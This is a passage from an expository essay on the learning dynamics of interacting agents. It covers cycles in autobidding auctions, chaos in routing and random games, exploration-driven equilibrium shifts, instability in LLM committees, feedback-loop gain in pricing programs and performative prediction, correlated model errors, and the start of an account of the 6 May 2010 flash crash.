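In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium whenever both players' average regret goes to zero. This is useful to someone who needs only the solution and not the path the learners took. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) describes an algorithm that runs two opposed learners and returns the average of all their steps.

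Long-run averages are much less useful to people who are exposed to each day's outcome, because averaging each agent separately hides how their actions coincide. When Ash and Birch switched roads together every evening, each used the bridge on half of all mornings. They would have had the same averages if they had chosen roads by tossing separate coins, but the mean trip would have been 35 minutes. The actual trips averaged 45 minutes because both fleets were always on the same road.

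*A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, an experiment with human players, shows how easily average play can mislead. Fixed pairs played one of two games with three actions each, and theory predicted that one game's equilibrium would be unstable under learning. Average play was close to equilibrium in every version, yet the data contained strong cycles. Theorists have increasingly turned to *last-iterate convergence*, in which the policies themselves settle. One reason, according to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), is that it reflects the learners' actual decisions.

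Averages can converge slowly even when they are used to compute solutions. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, measure how much the two players together could still gain by best responding to each other's averages. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they construct a zero-sum game in which this potential gain shrinks only as t^(−1/k), where t is the number of rounds. For k = 4, the game has 20 actions per player, and reducing the potential gain to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in some zero-sum games with a range of equilibria, the average approaches the range but keeps moving.

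Outside zero-sum games, the average may not approach an equilibrium, as in Shapley's game. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou, the averages in a stable cycle under fictitious play reach equilibrium if the cycle has four steps, as in matching pennies, but not if it is longer.

### Automated bidders

Online advertisers increasingly use programs to bid for them. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) analyses such programs in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder maximises its profit in these auctions by bidding its true value, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. But advertisers often give the program a different goal, such as getting as many purchases as possible at an average cost of at most $2 each.

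With that goal, truthful bidding is no longer best. In one example, truthful bids win two items that are worth 8 in total and cost 7. Raising all bids by a sixth also wins a third item, which is worth 7 and costs 8. The program now pays 15 for items worth 15, which just meets its target, because the surplus of 1 on the first two items offsets the loss of 1 on the third.

Each program therefore multiplies all its values by a single number, the *bid multiplier*. It raises the multiplier when it has money to spare and lowers it when it overspends, at a rate equal to the surplus or shortfall. This rule is simple, but it is part of the learning loop because past results change what the program bids for the same item.

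Two such bidders settle down under mild conditions, but three may not. Suppose each of three advertisers has a favourite item and a second choice worth half as much, and each one's second choice is the next one's favourite. If the first raises its bids, the second pays more for its favourite, overspends and lowers its bids. That makes the third's favourite cheaper, so the third raises its bids. The first then overspends and lowers its own bids, reversing its original increase, and the bids oscillate. Simulations from different starting points all ended up on the same cycle, whereas the orbit in the xy example depends on where the agents start.

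A ring of four bidders settled with alternating high and low multipliers, while a ring of five oscillated. Nine bidders in three linked rings produced a pattern that never exactly repeats. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of bidding can even be chaotic. These are small, purpose-built markets in which the same items come up every time and the programs predict values and competition perfectly. The results show that a simple, practical rule can cycle, but not how often it does so in real advertising markets.

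A program's average surplus over a period equals the change in its multiplier divided by the length of the period, so if the multiplier stays bounded, the advertiser meets its target on average in the long run. An advertiser that reviews its spending once a year may never notice the cycle, but a week-long campaign could fall entirely within an expensive stretch.

The instability depends on both the bidders' goal and the payment rule. According to the survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), bidders that maximise profit within a budget converge to a unique equilibrium in second-price auctions, under certain conditions. Paes Leme and colleagues also tried making the winner pay a weighted average of its own bid and the second-highest. In one simulated market, the oscillation stopped once the second-highest bid's weight fell below about 85%. If winners pay what they bid,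 the programs always converge to bidding their true values. But using one multiplier for every item may not be the best strategy in such an auction, so advertisers might switch to programs that bid differently.

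## Chaos and sudden shifts in learning

An observer can predict a cycle after watching it repeat a few times, but chaotic learning never repeats. Other learners settle into one state, then jump to a very different one after a tiny change in how much they explore. Both behaviors can occur in games with only two actions.

### A population on two roads

In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) study a large population of drivers who choose between two roads every day. A share x takes road one, the rest take road two, and the travel time on each road is proportional to its traffic. The two travel times are equal when x equals a balanced share, b. This split is the only equilibrium and also minimizes total travel time, so any excess travel time comes from the drivers' failure to settle there.

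All the drivers learn by *multiplicative weights*, a member of the regularized family described above. After each day, a driver multiplies the probability of each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's cost, where ε (epsilon) is the learning rate, and then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The next day's share on road one is

new x = x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b)))

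Here a measures how strongly the drivers respond. In suitable units it is N × ln(1/(1 − ε)), where N is total traffic and ε is the learning rate, so for small learning rates it is roughly Nε. Traffic matters because a given imbalance between the roads creates a larger difference in travel time when there are more cars, and drivers respond to the size of that difference.

The formula is easier to analyse through the odds, x/(1 − x). Each update multiplies the odds by e^(−a(x − b)), so their logarithm falls by a(x − b). Suppose the share is off balance by a small amount d. The update then lowers the log odds by ad. Near b, a small change in the log odds changes the share by b(1 − b) times as much, which gives

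new d ≈ (1 − ab(1 − b)) × d

The loop gain is the size of the factor in brackets. It is below 1 only if a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 when b = 0.5.

With b = 0.5 and 60% of drivers starting on road one, setting a = 4 makes the factor zero, and the share moves to about 0.50 in one step. If a = 12, the factor is −2, so each correction overshoots by about twice the original error. The share goes to 0.31, 0.81, 0.09 and 0.93, and ends up alternating between about 0.07 and 0.93. Each day, nearly everyone takes the same road, but the road changes from one day to the next, as it did when Ash and Birch switched together.

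Chotibut and colleagues prove that with b = 0.5, any a above 8 leads to a two-step cycle of this kind from almost every starting point. The average share is still exactly one half, but at a = 12 the average cost is 74% higher than with an even split. As a grows, the average cost approaches its maximum, twice the optimum.

Extra traffic can push the system past the threshold even if nobody's learning rule changes. With a = 6, an error halves every day. If traffic rises by half, a becomes 9, small errors grow by a quarter each day, and the share ends up alternating between 22% and 78%. Halving a small learning rate roughly doubles the traffic needed to reach the threshold, but enough traffic will reach it at any fixed rate. According to Chotibut and colleagues, even a shrinking rate fails to restore order if traffic keeps growing to match.

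### When the roads differ

If b is not one half, raising a can produce chaos. For b = 0.7, the share starts alternating between two values once a passes about 9.5. As a rises further, the share cycles through four values and eventually stops repeating. The table shows two populations with a = 17 that start a tenth of a percentage point apart.

| Updates | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
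| **First population's share** | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.999 | 0.549 | 0.267 | 0.783 |
| **Second population's share** | 0.601 | 0.356 | 0.999 | 0.472 | 0.539 | 0.212 |

Over the first 15 updates, the gap grows from 0.001 to about 0.08, an average increase of roughly a third per update. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the long-run average of the logarithm of the growth factor per update, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. These 15 updates give an estimate of 0.29. At that rate, measuring the starting share ten times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about eight days.

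Chotibut and colleagues prove that for every b other than 0.5, *Li–Yorke chaos* occurs when a is large enough. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating.

The definition is weaker than it sounds, because it does not require typical starting points to belong to that set. With b = 0.7 and a = 20, the system has a three-step cycle, which is enough to satisfy the whole definition. Yet populations that start at 0.2 or 0.6 settle into that cycle, with shares of about 0.13, 1.00 and 0.97. These populations learn faster than those with a = 17, but their behavior is easier to predict.

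Real drivers learn at different speeds and from different starting points, and this variety helps to steady the population to some extent. If b = 0.5 and every group of drivers splits evenly at equilibrium, the calculation above gives the same threshold of 8, but it applies to the population's average value of a. A slow half with a = 2 can therefore steady a fast half with a = 12, since the average is 7, but not one with a = 20, which raises the average to 11.

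In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) prove that a mixed population settles if all its members learn slowly enough, and is Li–Yorke chaotic if all of them learn fast enough and the roads differ. One simulation had 999 types of agent, with b = 0.3, values of a from 6 to 42 and widely spread starting points. The types' road use was still changing erratically after 20,000 rounds. The population's average use of each road still approached its equilibrium value over time, but a single type's average need not match that type's equilibrium. In a simulation with two types, total costs were sometimes lower under chaos than in a regular cycle, but always higher than at equilibrium.

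### How common chaos is

An earlier example has only two players and runs in continuous time. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock-paper-scissors between players who shift probability towards moves that do better than their current average. They varied the payoff for a tie, which might favour one side if, for example, two broadcasters show the same kind of programme and viewers think one of them makes it better.

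When a tie gave both players a payoff of zero, they circled the equilibrium in regular orbits. When a tie gave one player 0.25 and the other −0.25, three of the five tabulated starting points led to chaotic paths, and at 0.5 four did. The largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.06 per unit of time, so a small difference between two paths doubled roughly every 11 units. Regular and chaotic paths were so finely interwoven that it was impossible to tell from an arbitrary starting point which kind would follow.

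Despite this chaos, the players' long-run average payoffs are the same on every path as at the equilibrium, although payoffs vary more along the way. Chaos in the congestion game does leave drivers worse off on average, so Bielawski and colleagues consider chaos among agents with aligned interests more worrying.

Sato and colleagues also suggest why better learners might not remove the chaos. If one player learns in a regular pattern, an opponent who can extrapolate the pattern will exploit it. They therefore conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at equilibrium or in chaos, since in both cases there is no pattern for an opponent to exploit.

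To find out whether such games are exceptional, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 moves per player. Each player kept a score for every move and updated it by

new score = (1 − α) × old score + expected payoff against the opponent's current mix

They then chose each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). A high α (alpha) means a short memory, and a high β (beta) means small differences in score have a large effect. A move with a steady advantage of 1 builds up a lead in score of 10 if α = 0.1 and 100 if α = 0.01, so a long memory makes the players respond more strongly, and the ratio α/β largely determines what happens.

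The other important factor was the correlation between the two players' payoffs. In nearly zero-sum games, play converged to a fixed point when players had short memories. When memories were long and payoffs were uncorrelated, play usually cycled or became chaotic. When memories were long and payoffs were positively correlated, play converged to one of many possible fixed points.

Some of the chaos was so complicated that it looked like noise. A move could be almost certain at one time and have a probability of 10⁻⁷² at another. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, because forecasting an opponent's path would take more data than anyone could collect. Total payoffs alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much as financial markets do. That resemblance is weak evidence about markets, since many other processes also produce such bursts.

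Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model beyond two players. For uncorrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, they derived the condition for a stable fixed point:

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred, so players in larger groups have to forget faster, or respond less sharply, if they are to settle. Two players in a zero-sum game become chaotic only as α/β approaches zero, but with three or more, chaos occurs over a whole range of values.

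When payoffs are positively correlated, however, adding players enlarges the region with many fixed points instead of making chaos more common. A game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with only four moves each at that size, and relied on theory for larger groups. Random payoffs also lack the structure of most real situations. A driver's travel time depends on how many others are on the road, whereas in a random game every combination of choices has its own unrelated payoff.

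### Sudden shifts from exploration

Learners that always converge can still change abruptly. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) study a smooth version of Q-learning in which the same ratio, α/β, acts as the exploration rate. At a resting point, each agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(reward/exploration rate). If the rate is zero, the resting points are Nash equilibria. If it is very high, the agents choose almost at random.

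One of their examples is the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare:

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Hunting stag gives a higher reward only if the other hunter does so more than 60% of the time. Suppose both hunters start with stag and slowly raise their exploration rates. At a rate of 0.36, there is still a resting point where each hunts stag about 85% of the time, with an average reward of 2.46. At 0.37, that resting point disappears, and at the only one left, each hunts stag about 2% of the time, with an average reward of 1.48.

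This happens because each hunter's exploration makes stag a worse choice for the other, who then hunts it less, which makes it worse for the first. Below the critical rate, about 0.363, this feedback dies out, but above it, it grows until both hunters settle on hare. Returning the rate to 0.36, or even to zero, does not undo the change, because the hare equilibrium exists at those rates too and the hunters are already there. An engineer who checked only the final exploration rate would see no reason for the drop in reward.

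The same mechanism can move agents out of a bad equilibrium. If the action that is safer under uncertainty is also better for both agents, enough exploration moves them to it permanently. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the gain or loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game, even if only one agent explores. When the agents prefer different equilibria, the outcome depends on how much each explores and when. This matters in practice because training schedules commonly start with high exploration and then reduce it, and some raise it again partway through.

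### Tests on neural networks and language models

These results come from idealised learners. In most of the models, agents know exactly what each action would have earned, including the ones they did not take, and their updates involve no randomness. Noise may not make much difference, since Sanders and colleagues report that the noisy version of the two-player model behaved similarly. They expect noise to make complex behaviour more common. But the games are far smaller than the settings in which modern AI agents operate.

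In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, chaotic learning dynamics "have not been seen in today's frontier AI systems". They add that chaos is rigorously defined only for deterministic systems, while *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) calls it well defined even with noise. One practical test for chaos is to run a system twice with the same random draws but slightly different starting points, so that noise cannot explain any separation between the runs.

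A further problem in deep learning is that training can be chaotic even without other agents. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports positive Lyapunov exponents in the training of single networks, depending on the learning rate. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to estimate the exponent for groups of agents. The method finds moments when the path of the agents' parameters passes close to an earlier point, then measures how quickly the two stretches separate. A positive exponent would not by itself show that the agents were destabilising one another. Showing that would require a comparison with an agent learning alongside partners that have stopped learning.

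Tests on language models have mostly examined sensitivity within a single conversation. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) found that researchers could induce and partly control instability in committees of language models, and that the instability persisted under deterministic execution. The paper explicitly does not claim to prove chaos or to show that all such committees are unstable. Each agent responds to the messages it receives, so this is closer to a reaction loop than to learning.

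Differences between runs can also have more ordinary causes. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and setting it to zero should remove the randomness. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that conversations among models still differed from run to run at zero, and attributed this partly to different initial conditions. Rounding can also cause differences, because computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) links such errors to unpredictable output even with fixed random seeds. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) avoids both problems in a study of five agents that discuss a policy choice as a committee for 20 rounds. It first establishes that the whole discussion can be replayed exactly, then changes one token (a word or part of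 a word) and traces the effects.

*Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) provides firmer evidence of a sudden shift, though again without learning. In its simulations, language models set the target speeds of up to 22 cars on a 230-metre ring road. Stop-and-go waves appeared at the highest traffic density once models controlled about 23% of the cars (roughly five), but there was no such threshold at the lowest density. The models consistently took several safety factors into account in their written reasoning, but small differences between their speed choices combined to produce waves.

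Other experiments found that larger groups are easier to predict. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), populations of models had to agree on one of two words. For each pair, one word became more likely to win as the population grew, and above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose that word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) also describes recent work that predicts a population's behavior from tests of a single agent.

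These findings are consistent with the theory, because agreeing on a word is a game of common interest, and Sanders and colleagues predict many fixed points and no chaos in such games. Competitive games would be a harder test. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that agents guided only by prompts have trouble reaching stable outcomes, especially when the equilibrium requires randomising. That could be chaos, a cycle or an inability to randomise well, and measuring how small differences grow would help distinguish these. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, nobody had measured a Lyapunov exponent for text generation even in a single language model.

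## How reactions amplify: gain, speed and similarity

Agents can destabilise one another even if none of them learns. Suppose bad news takes $1 off the price of a share, and a group of trading programs follows a fixed rule of selling whenever the price falls. Their sales lower the price by a further g dollars, where g is the loop gain. That fall sets off another round of sales, which takes off g² dollars, and so on. If g is between 0 and 1, each round is smaller than the one before, but the falls add up to

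1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

The $1 shock leads to a total fall of $2 if g = 0.5 and $10 if g = 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until something outside the rule stops it, such as the programs running out of assets to sell.

The total fall is very sensitive to g when g is near 1. Raising g by 0.05 makes the fall 11% larger if g starts at 0.5, but doubles it if g starts at 0.9. The gain depends on the number of buyers as well as on the programs. When there are few buyers, the same sales move the price further, so g can pass 1 without any change to the programs' rules.

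### Delay and speed

Programs that buy when the price falls make g negative. When g is −0.5, the $1 fall shrinks to 67 cents. But even a sensible correction can do harm if it comes late.

Suppose a control centre tries to keep the queue at the bridge at 50 cars. Every minute it adjusts the road signs to remove 80% of the excess shown on its traffic map. If the map is current, an excess of 10 cars falls to 2 after one minute and 0.4 after two. If the map is two minutes old, nothing happens at first, and then the signs keep turning cars away after the jam has cleared. The queue is almost 16 cars too short after six minutes and more than 21 cars too long after ten, and the swings keep growing. With this delay, the swings die out only if each correction removes less than about 62% of the excess. With a ten-minute delay, the limit is about 15%.

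People who supervise automated systems also respond with a delay. Suppose someone needs five seconds to notice a problem and press a button, and the loop gain is 1.1. If the loop takes a minute to go round, the disturbance has barely started to grow by then. If it goes round ten times a second, the disturbance has grown to 117 times its original size, unless some limit has stopped it first. Hammond and colleagues expect interactions to speed up as AI systems take over roles from people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, examines failures such as oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene.

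### A $23.7 million book about flies

In 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's.

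Each rule makes some sense by itself. The first keeps a seller's price just below that of its only rival. Eisen's preferred explanation for the second is that the seller did not have the book and needed a margin to cover buying the rival's copy if an order came in. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and then stopped. Together, they multiplied prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each round.

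The higher price was about $2.2 million when Eisen's laboratory found the listing. Ten rounds at that rate would take it to $23.7 million, where it peaked on 18 April. The next day, the first seller's price dropped to $106.23 and the second's followed to $134.97. Eisen concludes that someone had noticed the prices.

This was a reaction loop, because neither program learned. The multipliers stayed the same while the prices rose into the millions, and Eisen could predict the next price to five significant digits. A program that learned from its sales might have cut its price after a few weeks without a buyer.

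Starting from $134.97, the price takes 51 rounds to reach its peak, or about seven weeks at one round a day, so a weekly look at the listing would have been enough to stop it. The climb continued because neither program had an upper limit on its price and apparently nobody was watching. At one round a second, it would have taken less than a minute. The episode was harmless because nobody had to buy the book, whereas trading programs in a runaway market may buy and sell at the distorted prices.

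### When a model changes its own training data

Learning has its own loop gain. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model on the results, the data already reflect the model's influence. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative* and work out when repeated retraining converges.

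A small example, adapted from one of theirs, shows the loop. Without the model's influence, 70% of one group of applicants would repay their loans and 30% of another group would. But for each percentage point that a group's forecast is above or below 50%, the group's repayment rate rises or falls 0.2 points from that baseline. If the model predicts 70% for the first group, 74% repay. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% repay. The forecast settles at 75%, so the gap above 50% has grown from 20 points to 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25. This is the same formula as for the share price, with g = 0.2.

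The model is now *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. A different model would be more accurate, however. The average squared error is lowest with a forecast of 83% for the first group and 17% for the second, although about 77% and 23% would then repay. These forecasts are too extreme, but they make the outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. They also lower the second group's repayment rate.

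For models with many parameters, the gain depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- The *smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the loss (the penalty for the model's errors) can change when the data or the parameters shift by one unit.
- The *curvature*, γ, is the least that this slope changes when the parameters move by one unit.

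If the parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, which changes the slope at the old optimum by at most εβ. The new optimum is where the slope is zero again. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit, that point is at most εβ/γ away. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, and the process settles if this is below 1, or

ε < γ/β

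With γ/β = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the gain is at most 0.6, and ten retrainings remove more than 99% of the original distance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, or if the data are too sensitive to the model.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcomes then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe a similar jump in Wisconsin public schools, where the chance of graduating changes suddenly at a cutoff in the predicted score. Schools often give extra help to students below such a cutoff, who can then do better than students just above it.

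In the alternating example, retraining on all past outcomes solves the problem by bringing the forecasts towards one half. Old data made the learner with a changing partner slow to adapt, but here they damp the swings. Farina and Perdomo prove more generally that if a learner with low average regret ends by choosing at random among all the models it has deployed, the mixture is approximately stable. This holds however strongly the models affect the data, and even if several learners affect one another. But the mixture is stable only on average, and each student or borrower still faces one particular model. Finding a single stable model is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the problem becomes intractable, on standard assumptions, soon after the gain passes 1.

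The same arithmetic applies to the replacement loop, in which managers order the retraining because a rival's model is doing better.

### Several models at once

Several mapping apps may forecast travel times on the same roads. Drivers follow the forecasts, and the resulting traffic becomes training data for every app. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the stability condition to such cases. Let gᵢ be the most that company i's retrained model can move when the companies' models, taken together, have moved by one unit. Retraining settles if

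√(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) < 1

If every company has a gain of 0.3, the condition holds for 11 companies but not for 12. When the condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but retraining may still converge.

Adding companies does not always raise the combined gain. If traffic depends on the average forecast of n apps, each company's gain falls in proportion to 1/√n and the combined gain stays the same. New apps bring the system closer to the limit only if they increase the total effect of forecasts on traffic.

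Total influence is also decisive in the model in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022). Several forecasters, such as hedge funds, predict the same price, and each one's model pushes the price away from its own prediction in proportion to the forecaster's capital. Each forecaster divides its weight between two indicators and adjusts the split by multiplicative weights. If all forecasters start with the same split and learn at the same rate, the weight on the first indicator follows the formula for drivers choosing between two roads.

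In the market that Piliouras and Yu simulate, the balanced share is 0.7 and the strength of response is a = 20η(1 + L), where η is the learning rate and L is the forecasters' total influence. With η = 0.05 and L = 4, a is 5, and each update removes about 95% of a small deviation from the balanced share. With L = 14, a is 15, and each update reverses a small deviation and makes it 2.15 times as large. The simulated share varied chaotically in this second case, even when the forecasters had only noisy estimates of how to improve.

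Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, forecasters with a given total influence reach a stable point if they learn slowly enough. But at any fixed learning rate, however low, enough total influence produces Li–Yorke chaos, as enough traffic does in the road model. The proof of chaos relies on forecasters that start out identical and update in step, so it does not show what a more varied group would do.

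### Why similarity matters

Agents don't have to be identical for their similarity to matter. Suppose N agents each place an order whose size has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two orders is ρ. The variance of the total is

Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

For 1,000 independent agents, the second term is zero and the standard deviation of the total is √1,000 × σ, or about 32σ, because high and low orders mostly cancel. If ρ = 0.1, it is about 318σ, ten times as much, and if ρ = 0.01, it is about 105σ. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice between two agents, but its effect adds up across the 499,500 pairs that 1,000 agents form.

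The average of N agents with pairwise correlation ρ is as reliable as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. For 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.1, that is about ten. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to simulated traders that run on the same language model. At the measured correlation of 0.7, 1,000 of these traders are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

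Correlated orders make the total more variable, but they don't create a feedback loop unless the agents also respond to the resulting price change. If they do, similarity can raise the loop gain. Suppose each of 1,000 programs trades enough to move the price by a thousandth of its last fall. If 600 sell and 400 buy, the net effect is that of 200 sellers, so the gain is 0.2 and a $1 fall becomes $1.25. If 950 sell and 50 buy, the gain is 0.9 and the fall becomes $10, although each program reacts no more strongly than before.

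Similar agents can also steady a market. If 950 of the programs bought and 50 sold, the gain would be −0.9, and the $1 fall would shrink to 53 cents.

### Where similarity comes from

Many agents run on the same few models. Hammond and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only well-resourced developers can afford to build the most advanced models, and warn that agents built on the same model share its biases and weaknesses. Using another developer's model helps only partly, because training data overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

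Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical among people. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge.

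Later training can make agents more alike. Begin and colleagues tested models before and after preference training, which steers a model towards answers that evaluators prefer. The correlation between agents' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Between different families of models, it was about 0.40. These figures come from questions with two possible answers, so they do not measure how similarly agents would act with different instructions or different amounts of money at stake.

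Agents with nothing in common internally may still act together because they receive the same signal. Even if Ash and Birch bought their routing programs from different companies, both fleets would leave the bridge when the traffic map showed a jam. In a market, the shared signal is often the price, which the agents' own trades then change.

Simultaneous updates are another source of similarity. Hammond and colleagues warn that a single update by a model developer could accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of agents and applications. Spreading updates out can restore stability, as it did for Ash and Birch. In the road model with an even balance and a = 12, small imbalances doubled with every update. If only a random tenth of the drivers updated each day, they would shrink by about 30% a day, even though every driver would still use the same rule.

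## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and later market crashes

Financial markets provide some of the best evidence on reaction loops, because exchanges record every trade and regulators can find out who made it. The crash of 6 May 2010 is the most closely studied case. Researchers have reconstructed it second by second but still disagree about what caused it.

### Order books, market makers and fast traders

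An electronic exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of unaccepted offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The quantity on offer near the current price is the book's *depth*. Suppose buyers are waiting for 500 contracts at each price step. A single sale of 1,200 contracts uses up two steps and part of a third, so the best remaining bid is two steps lower. If buyers are waiting for only 50 contracts at each step, the same sale lowers the best bid by 24 steps.

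*Market makers* supply much of the depth. They offer to buy slightly below the current price and to sell slightly above it, and they earn the difference by reselling contracts to buyers who arrive a little later. They try to keep their holdings small because a large holding can lose a lot of money if the price moves. *High-frequency traders* do similar work with computers that react within thousandths of a second. They also profit by accepting offers that slower traders have not yet updated.

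The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon, and traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where no trader had a duty to keep quoting prices. A fund called SPY tracks the same index but trades on stock exchanges. When E-minis are cheaper than SPY, *arbitrageurs* buy E-minis and sell SPY or the underlying shares. This keeps the two prices close and carries selling pressure from one market to the other.

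### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, on 30 September 2010. All times below are New York time.

Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. Prices were falling, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used an execution program, a common service that splits a large order into small pieces. According to the CFTC, the client chooses a few settings, such as the time allowed or the largest share of trading volume. This program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of this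 size, the firm had taken price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

The program's rule created a feedback loop because its own sales counted toward the trading volume that set its selling speed. High-frequency traders who bought from it often resold within seconds to other high-frequency traders, and each resale added to the volume. Suppose every contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in all, including the original sale. The loop gain is then 0.09k. If k is 5, the gain is 0.45, and total volume settles at about 1.8 times what it would be without the program. If k is 10, the gain is 0.9, and volume settles at ten times that level. If k is above about 11, volume and sales keep growing until the program runs out of contracts. Albert Kyle, one of the economists who studied the trading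 records, calls the rapid resale a "hot potato" effect. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, he says it made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

For the first few minutes, the buyers included high-frequency traders, other market makers, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs. The high-frequency traders' purchases slowed the fall in price. But they did not want to hold the contracts for long, and shortly before the low they sold about 2,000 of them aggressively. The falling price contributed to their decisions to sell, and their sales lowered it further.

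Meanwhile, the arbitrageurs sold SPY and individual shares against the E-minis they had bought, which spread the price drop from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchanges in New York.

By 2:45, high-frequency traders were passing contracts to one another very quickly. In about 14 seconds, they bought and sold more than 27,000 E-minis, roughly half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The market would have seemed busy to a program that measured volume, although hardly anyone was willing to keep what they bought.

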